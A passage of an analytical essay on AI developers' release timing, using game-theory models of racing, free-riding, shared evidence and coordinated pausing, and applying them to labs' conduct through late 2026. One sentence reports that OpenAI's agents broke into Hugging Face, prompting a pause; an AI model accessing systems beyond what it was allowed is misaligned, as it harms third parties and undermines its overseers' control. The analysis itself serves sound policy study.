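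The formula for early release can accommodate a very large D, but the results are hard to use. Jones's figures imply a value of about $10 million for an American life. If we apply that value to all 8.2 billion people alive and assume a safe system earns $100 billion per period, extinction would cost about 820,000 times what the system earns in a period. With C = 2 and tests that catch 90 per cent of unsafe systems, early release would be better than waiting only if p was below about one in 220,000. Even after a clean test, release would be worthwhile only if p had been below about one in 52,000 before the test.

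No developer could show that a risk was that small. In an earlier example, ten years without an accident hardly changed the probability that a system carried a 2 per cent annual risk of catastrophe. Applying the standard to every system would mean rejecting nearly all of them, including systems that could save many lives, so the answer depends on whether extinction is a realistic possibility for the particular system. For a customer-service assistant it presumably isn't, so a much smaller D applies.

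Extinction also removes the main argument for releasing a system to learn from it, because no second period follows in which anyone could use the evidence. A release can still provide evidence about less severe faults, but only if those faults appear before the fatal one.

Liability stops working long before that point. The rule L = D/(1 + C) requires a developer to pay a third of the harm when C is 2. If a disaster cost $30 trillion, the developer would owe $10 trillion, more than any company could pay. A company worth $1 trillion would have no more financial reason to avoid a disaster ten times as bad, because either would bankrupt it. The fear of lawsuits can therefore make a developer too cautious about failures it could pay for while leaving it too reckless about larger ones.

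## What happens when developers can see more of each other's evidence and progress

Openness might deter disasters that liability can't. If developers knew more about one another, they could perhaps avoid both the race and the standoff, depending on what they can see. A developer can share evidence about safety, such as test results, reveal how far its capabilities have advanced, or show its rivals that it has slowed down. Researchers have modelled all three kinds of openness, and each can backfire in some conditions.

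### Why one optimist is enough

Suppose five developers each have a system that would do more harm than good, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. That leaves a 41 per cent chance that at least one of them releases. If each of N developers errs with probability q, the chance of at least one mistaken release is

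$$1-(1-q)^N$$

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this can happen without greed or bias. The agents in its model all want what is best for everyone, and their estimates are right on average, but the most optimistic one decides for the whole group. In one of the paper's examples, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia, but it took only one, a landowner named Thomas Austin, who brought in a dozen or two in 1859.

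The curse also works in reverse if any one developer can block a release. In the next table, each developer is assumed to have a 10 per cent chance of misjudging a system, whether it is harmful or beneficial.

| Who decides for the five developers | Chance of releasing a harmful system | Chance of blocking a beneficial one |
|---|---|---|
| Any one can release | 41% | 0.001% |
| One of them decides for all | 10% | 10% |
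| A majority | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All must agree | 0.001% | 41% |

A majority vote does well because it uses everyone's judgement and one extreme opinion can't decide the result. But voting helps only if developers make different mistakes. If all five relied on the same flawed test and were always wrong together, the chance of a mistake would be 10 per cent under every rule. When developers across the industry use similar methods, the curse is weaker, but they also gain less from pooling their judgements.

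A developer can also correct for the unilateralist's curse on its own. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that it imagine being the only one in favour of release and ask whether it would still go ahead. If the true values of projects vary as much as the errors in judging them, each of two developers should require an estimated benefit of at least 0.54 standard deviations, and each of four at least one standard deviation. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* also disputes the common view that the curse afflicts any group of agents. But a company seeking customers may want to be the only one releasing, which gives it less reason to hesitate.

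Bostrom and colleagues consider the objection that lone dissenters have often done good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably opposed leaking them. One of their replies is that other pressures may have made people too deferential, and the unilateralist's curse partly corrected for that. The same could happen in AI if liability or free-riding already holds back a worthwhile release, in which case one overconfident developer may benefit everyone by going ahead.

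One drawback of pooling evidence is that developers have less reason to run their own tests if they expect to see their rivals' results. Similarly, public accident records gave developers in the accident model a reason to wait.

### When a race cancels the benefit of shared evidence

Shared evidence may also achieve little if the first developer to act takes the whole market. Bobtcheff and colleagues study a race in which firms can launch the same project. A good project pays 1 to the first firm that launches it, and a bad one pays nothing. Either way, the firm can't recover the cost of launching. While they wait, all the firms do research that may prove the project bad but can never prove it good. Bobtcheff and colleagues ask what changes if the firms have to publish their failures.

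Suppose a project starts with a 50% chance of being bad, and launching it costs 0.7. A firm breaks even once that chance has fallen to 30%. No firm can profit by waiting for more certainty, because a rival would launch first, so the chance is 30% at every launch whether or not firms publish their failures. Out of 100 such projects, firms launch all 50 good ones and about 21 of the 50 bad ones.

Disclosure changes only when firms launch. Suppose two firms each do research that exposes a bad project at a rate of 0.8 a year. They launch after about six months if they publish all failures, but neither launches for at least the first 13 months if they publish none. When failures aren't published, a firm can't tell whether its rival has found a flaw and given up, so it waits until its own research has made it more confident.

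Shared evidence would be much more useful if the two firms weren't racing. If they agreed on a launch date, published all failures and discounted the future at 10 per cent a year, they would wait about two years and four months before launching. They would launch only about one in 40 bad projects, compared with more than two in five when they race.

Secrecy delays launches, but the firms would still launch the same share of bad projects, so it would only postpone the harm. Someone who worries about harm more than the firms do might prefer secrecy because of that delay.

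These results change if one firm is more open than the other. The secretive firm learns from both firms' research, while the open firm learns mainly from its own. The secretive firm can therefore wait longer without fear that its rival will launch first. Bobtcheff and colleagues find that the firms' combined profit is highest when one discloses everything and the other nothing. A rule that makes both firms more open by the same amount can lower their combined profit if the winner takes nearly everything, but raises it if the runner-up still earns enough.

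A developer is therefore at a disadvantage if it publishes its failures and its rivals don't, even if nobody blames it for those failures. There is also some evidence that firms act on such news. Bobtcheff and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which Krieger found that drug companies became more likely to abandon a project after seeing a rival abandon one based on similar technology, even though they then had one fewer competitor.

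In the model, the first launch ends the contest, so developers cannot learn from a rival's launch. The model therefore applies better to research before release than to evidence from a release.

### Knowing how close the rivals are

A developer can use news about capability to judge how much it could gain by cutting corners. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the technical report behind the 2016 article, compares races in which teams know more or less about each other's capabilities. Each team draws a capability at random between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works without causing a disaster.

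A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A larger μ makes capability matter more relative to cutting safety. The following table applies the model's formulas to two teams.

| Enmity (e) | Importance of capability (μ) | Risk if teams know nobody's capability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if both know both |
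|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

The race is safest when teams don't even know their own capability, because a team that doesn't know whether it is strong or weak can't tell when a risk is worth taking. When they wrote, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to this situation because nobody knew how hard the problem was. The description poorly fits companies that regularly test their models against their rivals'.

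For such companies, the last two columns show that public knowledge makes close races more dangerous and one-sided races less so. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, but a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. When both teams know both capabilities, the leader takes risks if the other team is close behind. With e = 1, a leader ahead by 0.25 chooses a safety level of only 0.25, while one ahead by 1 can be completely safe.

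Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to the model. Their contestants are two states, and the one that performs better is more likely to win but isn't certain to. If a state's performance is ahead by d, its chance of winning is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-md}}$$

where m measures how decisive a lead is, and e here is the mathematical constant, not enmity. With a lead of 0.5, a state wins 62 per cent of the time if m is 1 and 99 per cent of the time if m is 10. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is less dangerous than private knowledge unless leads are highly decisive.

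The results differ mainly because Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the best score always wins. Two closely matched teams then have a strong reason to cut safety, since a tiny advantage decides the race. If luck matters, a small cut in safety barely improves a team's chance of winning. The reduction in risk when a team learns that its rival is far behind can then outweigh the increase when it learns that its rival is close.

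Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this calming effect with the atomic bomb. Albert Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing to support the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. The American programme had gone ahead out of fear of a German programme that was much less advanced than it seemed.

AI developers may be in more than one kind of race. In the usage data described above, most early leads faded quickly, which suggests that small leads in ordinary products are not very decisive. A small lead in automating AI research could be far more decisive. Publishing exact progress on automating AI research could therefore do harm, even if publishing exact progress on ordinary products was harmless.

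Learning that a rival is far ahead won't always make a developer more cautious either. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, an earlier model by Stafford and others found that a larger gap increases the risk if the rivals are very hostile and reduces it if they are not. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), describes the lower-risk case, in which a state that is behind doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up.

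A leader can also share the discoveries themselves. In Gan's model, immediate publication of all capability findings ended the contest by putting all developers at the same level. *The IAEA Solution* analyses a more limited deal in which the leader shares some discoveries and the developer that is behind agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. Such a deal can sometimes hold without outside enforcement.

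### Seeing a rival stop

A developer that is willing to slow down if its rivals do needs to know whether they have. *Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models two firms that each advance at full speed until they stop for good. Each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. The hazard depends on the more advanced firm's technology and disappears once both firms have stopped.

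Let x be a firm's technology, π its yearly profit and λ the hazard. If its rival stands still, the firm gains by advancing until

$$\frac{\partial \log \pi}{\partial x}\leq\lambda(x)$$

The left-hand side is the proportional growth in profit from a little more progress, and the right-hand side is the rate at which the firm risks losing everything.

When the firms can see each other stop, this rule limits how far they go. Suppose they are level and have reached the point where neither would continue if the other stood still. If one stops, the other sees it and stops too, so neither has to fear being left behind. Before that point, if one firm stopped, its rival would move ahead. The rule also sets a minimum, which is where a firm would stop if its rival had never made any progress.

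One of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations shows how far apart these points can be. In it, the hazard starts at 20 per cent a year and rises by about half each year. Technical progress makes each firm's product more valuable and wins customers from the rival.

| Stopping point | Years of progress | Chance of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|
| Highest combined profit | 1.0 | 22% |
| Earliest possible in equilibrium | 1.9 | 44% |
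| Latest possible in equilibrium | 3.5 | 78% |

The probabilities follow from the assumed hazard and aren't forecasts. In the equilibrium Fudenberg and Koh calculate for these figures, both firms stop at the latest point. Perfect visibility prevents an endless race, but the firms are still far too reckless by the joint-profit benchmark. They compete for customers neither gains in the end, as the early releasers did in the race example.

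### How delay and distrust affect stopping

Firms may also learn only after a delay that a rival has stopped. In another of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the hazard is a constant 1 a year, so a race lasts about a year on average before disaster. Racing forever is worth about 1.2 times a firm's current yearly profit, while stopping together at once is worth 10 times that profit. Because stopping is worth so much more, an endless race can be an equilibrium only if news that a rival has stopped takes more than 15 years on average to arrive. With a hazard of 0.6, the threshold would be seven years.

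With shorter delays, both firms eventually stop, but each prefers the other to stop first, because the one that stops later makes a little more progress before it hears the news. Both therefore keep going for a while, and Fudenberg and Koh show that this extra time shrinks towards zero as news arrives faster.

Distrust is a bigger obstacle. Suppose each firm thinks its rival might be a type that never stops, whatever happens. Trust is the probability that the rival is willing to stop. Fudenberg and Koh identify three levels:

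- With low trust, both firms race until disaster in every equilibrium, even if both would in fact have been willing to stop.
- With medium trust, they may stop together at once or race forever, depending on what each expects.
- With high trust, a firm may be willing to stop first, and two willing firms are unlikely to race forever.

The boundaries depend on how quickly firms notice a stop. The next table calculates them for the example with a hazard of 1.

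| Average delay before a firm notices a stop | Trust is low below | Trust is high above |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 7% | 30% |
| 2 years | 9% | 17% |
| 1 year | 11% | 11% |
| 6 months | 8% | 8% |
| 1 month | 5% | 5% |

If trust is 10 per cent and the delay is two years, the firms can agree to stop together. If better monitoring cuts the delay to one year, they can no longer agree to stop, and both race in every equilibrium. If the delay falls to six months, stopping together becomes possible again. With these figures, delays between about 10 and 18 months are harmful.

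Faster news about a rival does harm at first because it makes cheating on a joint stop less risky. A firm that has agreed to stop on a certain date can instead carry on until it has confirmation that its rival stopped. If confirmation takes years, the firm runs a large risk of disaster while it waits. If it takes only one year, waiting is more tempting, and since both firms think this way, neither stops. When news is faster still, one firm can risk stopping first because a willing rival will soon see it and follow.

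Firms that wait for confirmation resemble the free-riders in the accident model, except that they are waiting for proof of a rival's restraint rather than evidence about safety.

Above the high-trust boundary, the chance of an endless race falls quickly as trust rises. If trust is 50 per cent and the delay is two years, the chance that two willing firms never stop is at most 4 per cent. With a delay of one month, it is at most 0.3 per cent.

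All the trust boundaries in the table are low because the example assumes that racing is very deadly. With a hazard of 0.6 and a delay of one year, trust would have to exceed about 25 per cent, rather than 11, to rule out certain ruin. Firms that think the danger is moderate therefore need to trust each other more.

The results also depend on the assumption that stopping ends the danger. If a finished system stays dangerous, stopping only prevents the risk from growing. Fudenberg and Koh show that the rule for stopping then becomes

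$$\frac{\partial \log \pi}{\partial x}\leq\frac{\lambda'(x)}{r+\lambda(x)}$$

where λ′ is how fast the hazard rises with further progress and r is the discount rate. A severe hazard that doesn't rise gives firms no reason to stop. A higher level of risk can even prolong the race, because firms that already expect to lose everything have less to protect. With the figures from the first illustration, two firms that are level never reach the point where this rule tells them to stop, so the upper limit of 3.5 years disappears.

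### Slowing down together

Real developers can slow down without stopping, and can speed up again later. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* allows for both in a model where the safety threshold advances at a fraction g of a racing firm's speed. Once the leading firm has passed the threshold, a pause ends the danger only when the threshold catches up.

Fudenberg and Koh compare racing at full speed with pacing, in which firms that are level keep to the speed of the safety threshold once they have reached it. Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate a, and its rival's progress lowers it at a smaller rate b. If the hazard above the threshold is constant, two limits determine the outcome:

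$$\text{lower limit}=(1-g)(a-b)\qquad\qquad\text{upper limit}=(1-g)a$$

When the hazard is below the lower limit, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. Between the limits, both are equilibria. Above the upper limit, pacing is an equilibrium and universal racing is not. If the hazard rises with distance above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable.

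The lower limit is the extra growth in each firm's profit when both race instead of pacing. If the hazard is below that limit, both firms earn more by racing, so racing is not a mistake by the joint-profit benchmark, although society may lose heavily. If the hazard is between the limits, both would earn more by pacing, but a firm that expects its rival to race will race too. If the hazard is above the upper limit, a firm that is ahead prefers to keep to the safety threshold until its rival catches up, even if the rival never slows down.

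The table sets a = 0.4 and b = 0.3 and shows how safety research changes the limits.

| Speed of safety progress compared with racing (g) | Hazard below which firms can't sustain pacing | Hazard above which universal racing breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8% a year | 32% a year |
| 0.5 | 5% a year | 20% a year |
| 0.8 | 2% a year | 8% a year |

Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain because firms give up less growth by keeping pace with it. But even when safety advances at 80 per cent of racing speed, firms race if the hazard is 1 per cent a year, which would be an alarming risk for everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a disaster costs firms only their future profits. If firms also cared about the harm to others, they would find it easier to sustain pacing.

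Firms can also support pacing with a threat. Each firm keeps pace with safety until the other departs from the plan, then races forever. When the hazard is at or below the upper limit, this threat sustains pacing if and only if both firms prefer permanent pacing to a permanent race. If the hazard is below the lower limit and firms discount the future heavily enough, no threat or promise can prevent racing.

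### Hidden progress inside companies

A threat to race works only if firms can detect cheating. In Fudenberg and Koh's variant with a deployment lag, a firm's internal progress stays hidden until release, so it can race in secret for the whole lag and build a lead before its rival responds.

In the example with g = 0.5 and a discount rate of 15 per cent a year, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives the longest lag at which firms can still sustain pacing.

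| Hazard above the safety threshold | Longest lag that allows pacing |
|---|---|
| 5% a year | None |
| 6% a year | 8 months |
| 8% a year | 2 years |
| 10% a year | 3 years and 4 months |
| 20% a year or more | Any lag |

Hidden progress matters most when the danger is barely large enough to make pacing worthwhile. At a hazard of 6 per cent, firms that deploy within six months of finishing a system can sustain pacing, but firms that first use it internally for a year cannot. At higher hazards, a secret lead is less attractive because the firm is less likely to survive to benefit from it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing independent evaluators inside the companies could make internal progress visible sooner.

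Shorter lags never make pacing harder in this variant, whereas faster detection could destroy an agreement in *Racing to Ruin*. The variant has no firms that would race regardless of what others did, so no firm needs to wait for proof that a rival is willing to slow down. The warning in *Racing to Ruin* may still apply to companies that distrust each other.

In both papers, firms know the hazard from the start, so they never learn anything new about safety. If one firm races for two years without a disaster, its rival does not conclude that racing is safer than it seemed. Real developers probably would, and some might slow down to let a rival take the first risk. Real disclosures also mix the different kinds of information, since a safety warning can reveal how far a developer has advanced.

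## What AI developers have done so far

Nobody can observe p, β or k directly, but release dates, testing times and company statements are partly public. If free-riding were the main force, rivals would wait a long time after a pioneer's release, then release more once the pioneer's product had proved safe. If racing were the main force, they would release close together and test for less time.

Caution and haste can look alike in release dates. A rival that follows a successful pioneer after a few months may have been waiting for evidence, or it may have rushed out a product because it was losing customers. Dates are therefore most useful alongside evidence of why the developer decided to release.

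### GPT-2 and Google's chatbots

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write plausible paragraphs, and withheld the full version because it feared misuse. It released a small version right away, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

Much like the planner in Gans's model, OpenAI got the evidence it was waiting for from its own small releases rather than from a rival. It lost little by waiting, because it wasn't selling the model. But its control over the timing didn't last. In August, two recent graduates of Brown University published a copy of similar size, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Once anyone could get an equivalent system, withholding the original protected nobody, which is the reasoning behind Tan's suicide region.

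Google had a capable chatbot, Meena, in January 2020 and a better one, LaMDA, in May 2021, but it let only small groups try them. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public less than four months later. On dates alone, Google behaved as free-riding predicts, waiting a long time and then releasing soon after another developer had gone first.

However, ChatGPT gave Google little reason to think chatbots had become safer, because it still made things up, which was one of Google's main worries. It did show that people wanted such a product. Google's executives told staff in December 2022 that mistakes would damage its reputation more than they would damage a small start-up's. This corresponds to a large L, a high private loss from failure. Chatbots also threatened the advertising that Google sells alongside search results. Google's concern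 for its reputation and existing business explains its long wait better than free-riding does, and the wait ended because it feared losing customers.

### Release dates in 2025 and 2026

Releases have since become much more frequent. The table lists some of the leading developers' main releases over six months.

| Date | Developer | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5 |
| 29 September 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
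| 12 November 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.1 |
| 17 November 2025 | xAI | Grok 4.1 |
| 18 November 2025 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro |
| 24 November 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| 11 December 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 |
| 5 February 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| 5 February 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.3-Codex |

Four developers released models within 12 days in November 2025, which is weaker evidence of a race than it seems. OpenAI's releases in the table are about two months apart on average. If four developers each picked a random date in every two-month period, all four dates would fall within 12 days of each other in about 3 per cent of periods, so this would happen in roughly one year in six. Developers also buy similar chips, so they may finish training at similar times. The two releases on the same day in February suggest a race more strongly, because a company can hold a finished model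 until a rival releases one.

The release dates suggest that these developers did not wait long for safety evidence from rivals' models. A week is too short to learn much about rare failures from a rival's model, and they released anyway. They may have thought the risk was too low to need that evidence, in which case even the accident model predicts that everyone releases at once.

Executives' statements about timing can be more revealing. When the Chinese company DeepSeek attracted worldwide attention with its R1 model in January 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". He was responding to a competitor's success, and he mentioned no new evidence about safety.

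### Shorter tests

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, after about seven months of testing and other work. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that some testers of OpenAI's o3 model had less than a week, whereas GPT-4's testers had had up to six months. One GPT-4 tester said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. A week-long test would have missed them, so its β would have been lower.

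Competition could explain the shorter tests, and so could better tools. OpenAI said it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automation. A model that differs only slightly from its predecessor may also need less testing, because the predecessor's record in use is evidence about the new model too. Outsiders don't know how many unsafe models each test would catch, so they can't tell how much precision OpenAI gave up.

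In April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It set conditions, including that it would say publicly that it had made the change and that the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The statement makes the incentive to match competitors explicit, because a rival's release can change what OpenAI is prepared to release.

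None of this measures how far developers were from the joint-profit or social-welfare benchmark. In the earlier example, users gain twice what they pay (C = 2) and tests catch 75 per cent of unsafe systems. If a failure does a hundred times as much harm as a safe system earns in a period, early release is right when p is 4 per cent and wrong when it is 6 per cent. The release dates would be the same in both cases, and usually no disaster would follow in either.

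### What happens before the release date

Public release dates also understate how long people have been exposed to a system. GPT-4 existed for months before customers could use it, and developers now use their strongest models internally before releasing them. *AI Labs Want to Slow Risky Model Testing*, an article by the privacy-software company Captain Compliance, reports that OpenAI was using its Astra model this way in the summer of 2026 until it paused the work to improve its security procedures.

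Unreleased models, which a list of release dates would not show, can already affect people outside the companies that develop them. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models.

A developer that delays a public release may therefore be cautious towards its customers while still racing internally. Conversely, if a company stopped using a dangerous model internally but kept selling its older products on schedule, outsiders who looked only at releases would miss the change.

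### Slowing down in the summer of 2026

In January, Hassabis and Amodei said they would favour a pause if everyone paused. They were describing the kind of situation that Fudenberg and Koh model, in which mutual restraint and mutual racing can both be equilibria. But they gave up nothing by saying so, and an executive who wanted to race could say the same, confident that the other developers would not all pause.

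OpenAI gave up more in August, when it paused the Astra work and deliberately slowed some internal research after its agents broke into Hugging Face. The company was reacting to its own bad result, and such a result makes developers hold back in every model where they can test. Fear of lawsuits or new regulation would also have pushed it to slow down.

Not all of its rivals followed. Captain Compliance reports that Anthropic suggested earlier in the summer that a temporary slowdown might give safety research time to catch up, but later said less about applying the idea to its own plans. Over a thousand OpenAI employees and leaders of other laboratories, including Amodei, signed a letter urging the US government to support international efforts to pace development. The signatories acknowledged that companies and countries face intense pressure not to slow down alone.

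Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argued that any policy that slowed American releases, even by a month, could erode the country's lead as foreign systems advanced. He wanted the government to see new capabilities early so that it could strengthen critical systems, but he did not endorse a broad pause.

This is the argument from first-mover advantage, applied to countries. Its force depends on the size of the lead. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A one-month delay would use up a sixth of a six-month lead, or a twelfth of a twelve-month one. But if developers keep working while a finished model waits, repeating the delay before each release makes every model one month late, rather than adding another month each time. Delaying the use of new models for research is different, because it slows work on their successors.

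Zuckerberg's position also suits a company that wants to decide its own release dates. Justin Boitano of Nvidia said the rest of the world would not slow down if the United States did, a view that suits his company because it sells chips to competing developers. These interests don't make the argument wrong. A joint American and British evaluation found that Moonshot's Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model, still lagged in important respects, but the Chinese government had not endorsed a slowdown.

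Government reviews also make release dates harder to interpret. An executive order in June created a voluntary programme that lets companies submit new models for a federal security review 30 days before public release. A month's gap between finishing a model and selling it could now come from that review rather than from free-riding.

### The White House Accord

By September, the heads of AI companies were calling for a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. He blamed commercial incentives for a race to the bottom that makes the risks worse. Leaders of other large AI companies soon supported him, as Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*.

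On 29 September, five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They committed to four layers of safety measures. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), these are voluntary and cover internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The Accord sets no penalties.

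It also sets no limit on speed, so Gan expects it to lower risk without slowing the race. Basu (2026) sums up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The companies signed the same commitments on the same day, so none of them had to go first. This doesn't prove that they wanted a common rule all along, because they left out the one commitment that would have tested their willingness to slow down together. They also had another reason to sign. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to turn the framework into binding regulation, and companies that expect a law may prefer to help write it.

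The Accord could still affect release timing indirectly. Better audits raise β, and as in the race and standoff examples, better tests can make waiting more attractive without improving developers' decisions. Outside auditors might also help one company see whether another has slowed down, but only if the auditors can share their findings with other companies.

### Anthropic's delays in November

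Anthropic went further on 30 November, less than two weeks after its shares began trading. Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, and to improve its alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

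Anthropic had also held back finished models, pausing general releases and limiting one model's internal use. Amodei said the release pause was because the filters against misuse were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make future models more capable.

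Racing alone would not predict any of this. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Free-riding on what a rival's release might reveal doesn't fit well either, because the reasons he gives concern Anthropic's own filters, security and training. However, a free-riding company would have little reason to announce it.

The decisions fit better with a developer that gets an unsatisfactory test result and can repair the fault, a possibility that Choi and colleagues leave out of their model. They also fit with concern about a shared catastrophe. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams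 that build its models. This shift from speed to safety is the opposite of what *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* predicts for a firm with more rivals.

Anthropic's pause may just be part of a normal training cycle. A commenter on StanislavKrym's (2026) *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asked whether the company had finished pretraining one set of models and needed its computers for the later stages of training them. Another replied that staff would probably expose a sham, given how publicly Amodei had committed himself. Outsiders can't yet settle this, but the evaluators from METR and other organisations who now have "employee-like access" to Anthropic might be able to.

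Reputation may have played a part too. Nolan describes mounting criticism from AI safety researchers, a protest by more than 100 people outside Anthropic's offices on the day of its market debut, and a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety that Anthropic was not a safe laboratory. Amodei thinks a good reputation is commercially useful. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. If he is right, visible restraint attracts talent and perhaps customers, which offsets part of what a developer loses by waiting.

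Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement. Investors apparently did not expect the delay to cost the company much. But one morning's trading in a newly listed share is weak evidence, particularly as rumours about Anthropic's work on encryption were circulating at the time.

Finally, the timing suited Anthropic's political aims. Amodei announced the delay together with an outline for federal legislation, a few weeks after the Democrats won a new majority in Congress and shortly before the new Congress was due to meet. A company that has already taken on some of the burden of a rule is more convincing when it asks lawmakers to impose the rule on everyone.

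### How much time the delays buy

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. It is small mainly because Anthropic's research continues during the delay.

The 14-day waiting period would have a larger effect, though it sounds smaller, if Anthropic kept it up the whole time AI was taking over AI research. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same forecasting model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* to estimate how much it would delay superintelligence. The table compares their results with Lifland's and includes those for the longer wait that Amodei wants the law to require.

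| Length of wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months for 60 to 90 days | About 3.5 to 5 months for 60 to 90 days | 126 days |

The delay to superintelligence is longer than the wait itself because each new model starts helping with research later, which holds up its successors. Longer waits add less delay per day, about 2.6 days for each day of a 14-day wait and about 2.1 for each day of a 60-day wait. Gould and Bostock explain that researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

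All these figures come from one forecasting model, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm them. Lifland also stresses that the ranges around the medians are wide. Still, the figures are far from the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped pacing might provide. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the September proposal to a driver near a cliff in thick fog who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 50, though he now thinks 85 would have been a fairer figure than 50.

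If the estimates are roughly right, Anthropic's conduct is easier to reconcile with the racing models, because a firm in a race can accept a delay that barely affects when it finishes. The release pause might cost more, since it postpones sales, but Anthropic has not said how long the pause will last or how much revenue it expects to lose.

### OpenAI's proposed limits and the response of rivals

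OpenAI also published a proposal on 30 November. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, want developers to agree to limit how much more capable than people superintelligence becomes, with safeguards required before each increase in capability. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they still credit competition with driving progress and giving people choice.

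Any such agreement needs a way to measure capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Better models have lower perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options.

A shared limit would address the fear of being left behind, because a developer that stopped there would know that its rivals had to stop too. In that respect, the proposal fits the models in which firms would slow down together but not alone. It may also appeal to a company near the front, since it would keep others from overtaking that company. Like the January remarks, the proposal does not commit OpenAI to anything until others agree.

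Stanciuc (2026) had reported Pachocki's idea a week earlier, in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, so the proposal was not a reaction to Anthropic's delay. OpenAI's statement also did not announce a matching pause. By 5 December, only five days had passed, too few to tell whether any developer had slowed down or sped up in response. Companies plan large training runs months ahead, and a rival that decided to hurry would be unlikely to say so.

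OpenAI may instead have influenced Anthropic. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post believed that safety problems had already slowed OpenAI by about six weeks during the autumn. If so, Anthropic could delay by the same amount without losing ground, and the two companies would have slowed down together without an agreement. But Anthropic had declined to follow OpenAI's example in August, and Amodei gave no sign in November that he was matching anyone.

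Anthropic's CEO did make clear that the company's restraint has limits. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he considers halting AI development "infeasible and undesirable", in part because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. A commenter on the forum post used a version of Tan's saviour premium to defend Anthropic's refusal to stop on its own, supposing that AI has an 80 per cent chance of going well if Anthropic develops it and 60 per cent if anyone else does.

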